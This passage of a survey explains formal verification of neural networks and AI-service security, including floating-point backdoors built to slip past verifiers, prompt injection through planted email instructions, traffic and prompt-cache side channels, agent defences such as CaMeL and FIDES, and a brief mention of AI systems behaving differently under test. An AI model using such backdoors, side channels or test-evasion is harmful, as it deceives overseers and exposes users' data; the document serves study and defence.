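Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a user who wants certificates for changes of 8/255 has to accept a network that misclassifies more than 40% of the images.

A faster method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the score difference can change as the input moves. A point is certified if its score difference is greater than L × ε. In the first example, 3x − 2y changes by at most √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.61 per unit of straight-line distance, so the point (1, 1) has a certificate for any distance up to 0.27. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the check takes milliseconds and that researchers have recently applied it to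 models with billions of parameters. Because one constant has to hold everywhere, the check rejects some inputs that are robust.

Whatever the method, each certificate is about one input. Certificates for 10,000 test images provide no guarantee for a new image, which needs its own certificate.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Most of these proofs are about a network that calculates with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can represent only even numbers, and 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the operations:

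```
(2^24 + 1) − 2^24   =   2^24 − 2^24   =   0
(2^24 − 2^24) + 1   =   0 + 1         =   1
```

A single neuron may add thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run.

Two earlier attacks, from 2020 and 2021, also exploited rounding. Jia and Rinard used differences in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues caused numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on. Developers could counter the second attack by making the verifier's arithmetic more careful.

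Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that careful arithmetic in the verifier is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network with real numbers. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The sums above show the difference. A careful verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it follows the first order, it gets

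```
2^24 + 1          between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2
minus 2^24        between 0 and 2
```

which includes both 0 and 1. If it follows the second order, nothing needs rounding and it gets exactly 1. That is the correct answer for real numbers, so the verifier is theoretically sound, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds, and the more advanced methods built on them, have this weakness in general. Even a verifier that used exact arithmetic throughout would have it.

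Researchers tested real verifiers on a network that recognises handwritten digits, to which they had added a backdoor. A detector neuron computes a sum whose result depends on the machine, and one of the possible results makes the network change its answers. The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. Added in that order, the numbers give 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

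They built five networks with backdoors. One backdoor opens in 32-bit arithmetic, one opens in 64-bit arithmetic, and three depend on the order of addition. Each network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with its backdoor closed and 0.11% with it open. They ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, using two software libraries, each on a CPU and a GPU, with images processed one at a time or in batches of ten. They also tested the networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

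| Backdoor responds to | Environments that opened it | Configurations that missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | All with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In the easy network, changing the batch size was enough to change the order of operations. On a GPU with the PyTorch library, the same weights scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. Every verifier detected this backdoor because ordinary interval bounds happen to include the bad result. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, since these verifiers are not guaranteed to cover all orders either.

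The hardest backdoor was never triggered in any of the eight environments, so the last row of the table shows a missing guarantee, not a working attack. The precision result is more worrying in practice because someone could verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit without intending harm. Only the person who supplied the weights would need to be malicious.

Murray tested how much this matters when nobody has tampered with the weights by attacking the certificates of a formally verified program. The program, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), runs the Lipschitz check in exact fractions. In three ordinary 32-bit image networks, he found certified points with a differently classified point nearby, but only at distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, from 0.141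 to 0.3, he found no false certificate for any test image.

He then changed the weights of the digit network, adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. The two changes almost exactly cancel with real numbers, but in floating point they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on a set of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10. His search could have missed others. The certifier's proof remained correct because it applies to the network computed with real numbers, which had hardly changed.

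One response is to account for rounding in the certificate. Murray derives a limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within distance ε, and requires the score difference to exceed L × ε by at least that much. His new certifier rejected every false certificate he had found and still took milliseconds per image. It certified slightly fewer images on most networks. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but measuring the finished network in higher precision recovered most of it. The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but it assumes standard rounding and covers only fairly simple networks. The Python program that applies the theory has no machine-checked proof.

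An operator can also fix the order of operations so that the verifier can follow it exactly. *TAO* (2025) reports that software for removing such variation noticeably slows computation and adds engineering work. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst of all possible orders would be intractable for a verifier, so a fixed order may be worth the slowdown and extra work where safety depends on it.

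A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, with tools made for ordinary C code. These tools model floating-point arithmetic, so they can find faults that real-number proofs miss. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. It computes x / (1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. Manino and colleagues ran eight such tools on 912 pieces of network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

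### Faults in neural-network verifiers

A verifier for neural networks is usually a large program tuned for speed, without a small proof kernel like Lean's. Users can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input, but they normally have to trust a reported proof. Organisers of the verifier competition compare the tools' results, but this exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set of transformer networks, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound.

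In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for such cases by training networks to have known counterexamples that would be hard for verifiers to find. They generated 20 random inputs for each network. For ten of these, they picked a secret point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training the network to withstand ordinary attacks everywhere else. These two aims conflict, so they made two adjustments. They made the wrong class score only slightly higher than the right one at the secret point, because a large margin would lead an attack towards it. They also kept training against the attacks from the previous 300 rounds, because training only against new attacks tended to make the network vulnerable to old ones again.

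To test verifiers, researchers hid counterexamples in neural networks, then discarded any that strong attacks could find using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any verifier that reported a proof for one of these cases had to be wrong.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN, in one of its modes, and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten false properties. These errors were in networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and replaces the values in the window with their average. Both verifiers used the auto_LiRPA library, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When the windows overlapped, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the fault after they received the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false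 proofs for other kinds of network, and the cause is still unknown.

NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN would have confirmed each other's false results, much as lean4lean, whose code came from the Lean kernel, shared a fault with it. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, but it proved fewer of the properties that may have been true. None of the tools gave false proofs on the simpler networks, so the study isn't evidence that most verification results are wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the 2025 competition included tasks from SoundnessBench.

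In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools still had recorded errors, meaning wrong answers or counterexamples that were missing or invalid. The counts ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second overall with no recorded error. Rounding also complicates comparisons between the tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another "refuted". Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of their software.

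#### Checkable proofs

A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how this works for Marabou. Once branch-and-bound has fixed which neurons are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the list has no solution, a result called the Farkas lemma guarantees that someone can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. For example:

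```
 x − y  ≥   1
     y  ≥   2
−x      ≥  −2
--------------
     0  ≥   1
```

A checker needs only arithmetic to verify the multipliers, even if finding them took a long search. A complete proof contains one contradiction for each case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

The checker must be built as carefully as the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. A separate checker, written for the proof assistant Imandra, avoids both. But according to *PICID* (2025), it was the only formally verified checker for such proofs, and it could handle only small networks because it lacked basic optimisations. PICID instead writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read.

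Proofs can also become very large because they may have to cover a huge number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary steps made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and 30% to 88% faster to check. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so most results currently come without one. Even a checked proof would be about a network with exact real-number arithmetic, unless the checker's rules covered rounding.

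### Small changes and relevant changes

A certificate covers every change to an image up to a certain size, including many that no camera would produce, but it can leave out changes that cameras produce all the time. Suppose it allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. If the camera moves sideways by the width of one pixel, the values along the edge of a white line on a black road change by up to 255 steps. A person would hardly notice, but the certificate doesn't cover the new image. It also doesn't cover a slight rotation, fog, or a raindrop on the lens. Raising the limit to 255 would include all of these, along with every other possible image.

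Researchers can specify other kinds of change. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition concerns indoor scenes seen by a moving camera. The proofs cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration of a moving robot. Another set uses a second neural network to slant handwritten digits. That theorem covers the images the second network produces, and someone has to judge separately whether these look like real slanted handwriting. For text, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, turned the versions into lists of numbers, and defined a box containing those lists. A new wording with the same meaning may fall outside the box.

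A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If a network labels a dog as a cat, it may do the same for all similar images, and the wrong label then has a valid certificate. A network that ignores its input and always outputs "cat" has a certificate for every image at every distance, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a careless specification of sorting. Benchmarks often avoid this problem by requiring the network's label to match the one people gave the test image, but new images have no such label. If a new image belongs to none of the classes, any certified label is wrong.

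Certificates offer limited protection against an attacker because the network's operator can compute one only for the input that arrives. Suppose someone alters a picture of a stop sign until the network classifies it as a speed limit sign, then sends only the altered picture. Its certificate may confirm that the network classifies all similar pictures the same way. If there is no certificate, the operator knows that the picture is close to a boundary between classes, but not whether someone put it there. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods.

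### ACAS Xu

Some networks, such as those in ACAS Xu, have a property that matters more directly than robustness. ACAS Xu is a system for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding. Once a second it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. An early design looked up the advice in a table so large that researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks, which needed about a thousandth of the space. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network the system uses.

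These 45 networks have been a standard test for verifiers since 2017. One of the ten usual properties is that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers have proved it for most of the 45. The proofs originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed under two minutes for each.

Such a property is open-loop, because it concerns one output from one network. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of outputs. Each turn changes the position from which the system computes its next advisory, which may counteract the previous one.

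Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed easy conditions for the system, in which the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using the system follows all advice exactly and at once. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

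They first changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and directions to a grid before it runs a network. The network then has only a limited number of possible inputs, and each can simply be tried. They divided the unsafe situations into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time:

1. They calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last turn.
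2. They run the networks on the grid points in that region and keep those for which the system would have advised that turn.
3. They repeat this until no earlier position remains, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.

If no path leads back to a distant starting point, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the researchers replay it with the original networks, without rounding, to check whether the aircraft still come too close.

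The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one case, a fast aircraft approaches a slower one from behind, and the slower one is already moving out of its path. The system then turns the slower aircraft back, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without it. In a second case, the other aircraft is slow, at about 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

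None of this contradicts the earlier proofs. Even if a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead, the system can still turn too late or turn back a few seconds later.

The result applies to the 45 networks from the early prototype, which are also the ones used in the competition. It doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe or that the prototype made flying more dangerous overall. People judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions across many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure even if it causes an occasional collision.

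Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower conditions. Under their assumptions, the rounded system never allows an unsafe encounter if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found unsafe encounters. Random simulation would have been a poor substitute because, when the aircraft started at different altitudes, running 1.5 million simulated encounters turned up an unsafe one in only about 7 of 100 attempts.

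The method avoids much of the difficulty with rounding errors because it runs the networks instead of reasoning about their arithmetic. But it is practical only for networks with few inputs, since the number of grid points grows too quickly with the number of inputs to handle images. The guarantee applies to the rounded system, so an operator who wants it must also install the rounding step and accept slightly worse advice. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At 1,200 feet per second, two aircraft can pass through each other's 500-foot zone between checks, and covering that time would require another, more conservative calculation.

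## Information leaks from AI services and agents with proved parts

Most people use large neural networks through online services. Their requests travel over an encrypted connection to data-centre machines that also handle other customers' requests. Some services can also act as agents that read a user's email or change files. Researchers have proved security properties for parts of these systems, but an observer can still learn a lot from what the proofs don't cover.

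### Encrypted chat

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, has unusually thorough security proofs, despite gaps such as the Selfie attack. Roughly speaking, they show that someone who intercepts the traffic cannot read it or change it unnoticed. They do not promise to hide its length. The usual definition of secure encryption requires only that an attacker cannot tell apart the encrypted versions of two messages of equal length. With the ciphers that TLS normally uses,

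size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant. The timing of each packet is also visible.

This matters for chatbots because they send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the fixed part of each packet is 100 bytes, an observer sees the last row of this table:

```
token               Yes     ,    it    is   illegal     .
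length, with space    3     1     3     3         8     1
encrypted length    103   101   103   103       108   101
```

In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues recovered token lengths in this way and trained a language model to guess sentences that matched those lengths. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each token it sent.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation, which can work even if a service sends several tokens at a time. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model phrase a question about it in 100 ways. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted packets and the gaps between them, then trained decision trees, a recurrent neural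 network and an adapted language model to classify these records. They held back 20 phrasings for testing.

The researchers scored each classifier by its precision, averaged over every level of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough to detect the topic.

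Someone monitoring a real network would find far fewer conversations about the chosen topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, they report that an attacker could catch a fifth of the relevant conversations with 100% precision. That figure is less certain than it sounds, because the other numbers in their table fit a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations. "100%" therefore seems to mean that none of those caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would correspond to about four in 10,000, which would reduce precision to below 5%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections. But they found that the classifiers improved with more training data, and an attacker who sees many conversations by one person can combine the evidence.

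They tested three defences, with these scores in per cent:

| Defence | Service | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of random length added to each token | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Five tokens in each packet | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Fake packets at random times | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1 | 93.3 |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk, but it made the text appear in larger chunks. However, the attack scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which already sent four or five tokens at a time. Adding fake packets keeps the text flowing smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic.

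All these measurements predate the providers' fixes. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections, while other providers had declined or not replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the research, states that random padding on Azure reduces the attack until it is no longer a practical risk. This is the company's judgement of its own service, and the scores are not enough to confirm or refute it. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on the same Azure model without padding, lower than the later score with padding.

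A service could hide more by sending packets of one size at a fixed rate, whatever the model is doing. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) puts the extra bandwidth for one such scheme at over 100%. Schemes with less overhead have a poor record. Attackers used timing to break one that hid packet sizes, and packet sizes to break one that hid timing. A system called NetShaper has a proved limit on how much the traffic reveals and a setting that trades privacy against overhead.

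### Shared prompt caches

A customer of an AI service can also learn something about other customers by timing how quickly the service replies. Before a language model writes its first token, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each token. In most chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the service can store them and reuse them for another prompt that begins with the same text. For example, after someone sends "The quick brown fox jumps", the service can answer "The quick brown fox runs" sooner, but not "A quick brown fox jumps", because its first word is different.

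In exact arithmetic, reusing cached computation does not change a language model's answers, so a service that does this could still be proved functionally correct. Reuse does change the time to the first token. If customers share a cache, that delay depends on what other customers have sent, which violates noninterference once the formal model includes time.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of them. The researchers compared the response times with those for completely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. They reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. Each test cost at most about $8.

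The audit detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. For OpenAI and Azure, this was a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching, not a chat model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. A negative result did not prove that a provider had no cache. For example, the audit found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, although DeepSeek openly used a cache.

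An attacker can use such a cache to check a guess, for example whether anyone has recently sent a particular long document. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu and colleagues considered guessing it one token at a time, but could not reliably detect whether one more token was in the cache. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the attacker's own request puts the guess into the cache. The signal also weakened for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. The researchers thought prompts built from a known template, with blanks for personal details, might be easier to recover. Later attacks have aimed at full recovery, and according to *Mirage* (2026), one called PromptPeek can reveal prompts by testing possible continuations.

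The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each user, which stops one user's requests from speeding up another's. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep much of caching's benefit, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings, but *Mirage* lists the loss of shared beginnings as the main drawback. Both can be right, because a company may put the same long instructions in front of every customer's question. The provider can also delay replies to cached prompts until they take as long as new ones. Customers then lose the speed, but the provider still saves computing time.

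At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped the sharing that the researchers had found. Anthropic promises separate caches for each organisation in *Prompt Caching (beta)*, and Google Cloud confines the caches for Claude models to one customer project, according to its *Prompt caching*. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has had an option for isolating caches since version 0.9, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). A customer of a service that runs vLLM still has to find out whether the operator uses this option.

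### Agents that track where data came from

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as programs that read email or transfer money. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The model receives the request and the emails as one stream of text and may follow the planted instruction. Training and filters make this less likely but do not rule it out.

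CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what untrusted text can influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable.
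4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

A simplified version of their example looks like this:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(to = address, text = "Meeting at 3pm")
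```

A planted message cannot add a fourth line to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model return a false address, so CaMeL also needs labels. If the policy requires a trusted source for the recipient, the interpreter refuses the last call, even when the address is genuine, because genuine and false addresses carry the same label.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter, labels and policies being correct. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers named the lack of a formal treatment as a limitation.

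Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with optional injection attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed comparably on the tasks. A later test suggests that CaMeL reduces task performance more than this. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 97 of the tasks without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. In another 22, the policy allowed the plan, but the plan did not do what the user wanted. Most or all of the remaining 26 were refusals. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but it could not change whether an address is trusted.

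Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels and has a formal security guarantee. It gives each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a label listing who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text based on both. One policy allows actions with serious consequences only if they result from trusted data alone. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it.

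FIDES hides a tool's result from the planning model only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. It can also restrict the quarantined model to a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no. A policy may let the agent act on such an answer from untrusted text, because a single yes or no carries only one bit. However, the label records an answer's type but not how many answers the agent has used, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases.

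FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, when policies were off. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. FIDES's extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3% when policies were off.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It compares two runs with different secrets only if both follow the same sequence of steps. An agent that behaved as follows would satisfy it:

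```
if test_result == positive:   open the clinic's public page
else:                         open the news page
```

Neither request contains the test result, but anyone who sees which page the agent opens can infer the result. Enforcing noninterference would in effect require the agent to stop using tools with publicly visible effects as soon as it had read anything private, which the researchers considered too restrictive. Their model also leaves out timing and packet length, and treats the language model as deterministic.

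CaMeL has the same gap wherever a policy checks only a call's arguments, because which calls the agent makes, and how many, can also carry information. Encryption may not hide this pattern of calls. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cites an attack called AgentPrint, which identifies an agent's activities from its encrypted traffic.

Some designs from 2026 extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to agents that work together. If a planted instruction reaches one agent from a database and a second through another agent's report, both receive it as untrusted tool output, and it cannot change either agent's plan.

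### Permitted actions and wise actions

These policies limit who can influence an action and who can receive information, but they don't assess whether the action is a good idea. For example, FIDES can allow a message to contain untrusted text as long as the user chose the recipient. If an email falsely claims that a project has lost its funding, the agent may include the claim in a summary for the user's manager. The manager is a permitted reader and the user asked for the summary, so the agent breaks no rule.

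Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check a whole plan before the agent runs any of it. It converts the plan into a diagram with finitely many states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram. The rules can concern the order of events:

```
if the agent isolates a computer, it has already requested approval
if the agent opens a ticket, it later resolves or escalates it
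```

If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan.

The researchers wrote a safe plan for handling a security alert and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified CaMeL that only tracked untrusted data rejected one. This was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express. In another test, the user mentioned a colleague's suspicion and told the agent to skip the approval and isolate the computer. Tracking the source of data does not prevent the agent from skipping the approval, because the instruction came from the trusted user.

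The approach complements CaMeL's own checks but can't replace them. It fully covered 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, and some of the others depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a file. It can also reject safe plans, because it assumes a loop may run any number of times.

CaMeLoT's rules can be wrong too. One rule's description requires human approval before a drastic step, but its formula requires only that the agent has asked for it. In the plan that the researchers classify as safe, the agent sends the request and then isolates the computer without using the reply. Unless the approval tool itself stops the plan after a refusal, the agent can satisfy the formula and isolate the computer even though the human refused.

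### Confidential computing

Encryption in transit protects a prompt only until it reaches the provider. Confidential computing is meant to protect it from the provider as well. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it. The hardware also signs a record of which software is running there, called an attestation, which a customer can check before sending data. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server hardware with these features, and Nvidia's version covers the GPUs that run AI models.

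In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. An attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000.

The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption, SC Media reports. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted data is the same both times. An observer can't read the value directly but can see when it recurs. If a cryptographic routine writes one of two values depending on a bit of its key, the pattern of repeats can reveal the key.

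The researchers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The most damaging to lose were the attestation keys, because anyone who has one can sign a false statement that software is running under protection. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also allowed the researchers to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any protected environment, which a customer could not have detected by checking the attestation.

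Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Their guarantees cover attacks by malicious software, including the cloud operator's own, but exclude attackers who attach equipment to the memory connection. Customers who mainly fear remote intruders or other tenants lose little from this exclusion. It matters much more to customers who chose confidential computing because they don't trust the operator, whose staff can open the machine. These customers have to rely on locks, cameras and staff checks at the data centre, which the attestation does not cover.

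Hardware designers could hide the repeats by mixing a fresh number into the encryption at every write. The processor would then have to store these numbers and protect them from tampering, which takes memory and slows every access.

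## Proposals for AI systems with safety guarantees

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what information can influence an agent's actions, but they do not predict the effects of those actions in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proofs about those effects too. A powerful AI system would act only after a separate program had proved that the effects would be acceptable, or had established an upper limit on the probability that they would not be.

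Some proponents of safety guarantees argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system. The system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, and its inputs will change after deployment. They compare AI with bridges, because in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without machine-checked proofs, so the comparison is stronger evidence for good models than for formal verification.

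### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the output against the specification in the world model and issues a certificate. In the formula A ⇒ (M ⊨ P), M is the world model and P is the specification, but M now has to cover everything the system might affect that matters for safety, possibly including people.

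The certificate can be a proof that the specification always holds, a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or, at its weakest, an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time. With limited time, the estimate may be far off, because the calculation may have missed a whole class of bad outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. These are some of the levels:

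| Part | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges use their intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
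| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated search for bad inputs | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

The scales rank approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked, and the highest levels may be unattainable. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can combine several levels, for example an exact model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people nearby. An accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible, so the model can instead contain a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then prove safety for each one.

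An error in the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million:

```
one hour    (3,600 steps):       at least 99.6%
one day     (86,400 steps):      at least 91.7%
30 days     (2,592,000 steps):   at least 7.5%
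```

The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but the probabilities still multiply unless new observations improve the model. The value of ε also has to come from observation, because it cannot be proved.

### A DNA order from input to certificate

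One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA to order and refuses dangerous sequences. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* how a program might check whether a virus could infect a human cell. Combined with the probability limit that Dalrymple and colleagues want, the process could look like this:

1. A customer submits a DNA sequence.
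2. A program works out which proteins the sequence codes for.
3. The world model pairs each of them with every protein on the surface of human cells, and calculates whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus in.
4. The verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of this for each pair, and adds up the limits.
5. If the total is below the limit in the specification, the verifier issues a certificate.
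6. The machine checks the certificate, confirms that it belongs to this sequence, and makes the DNA.

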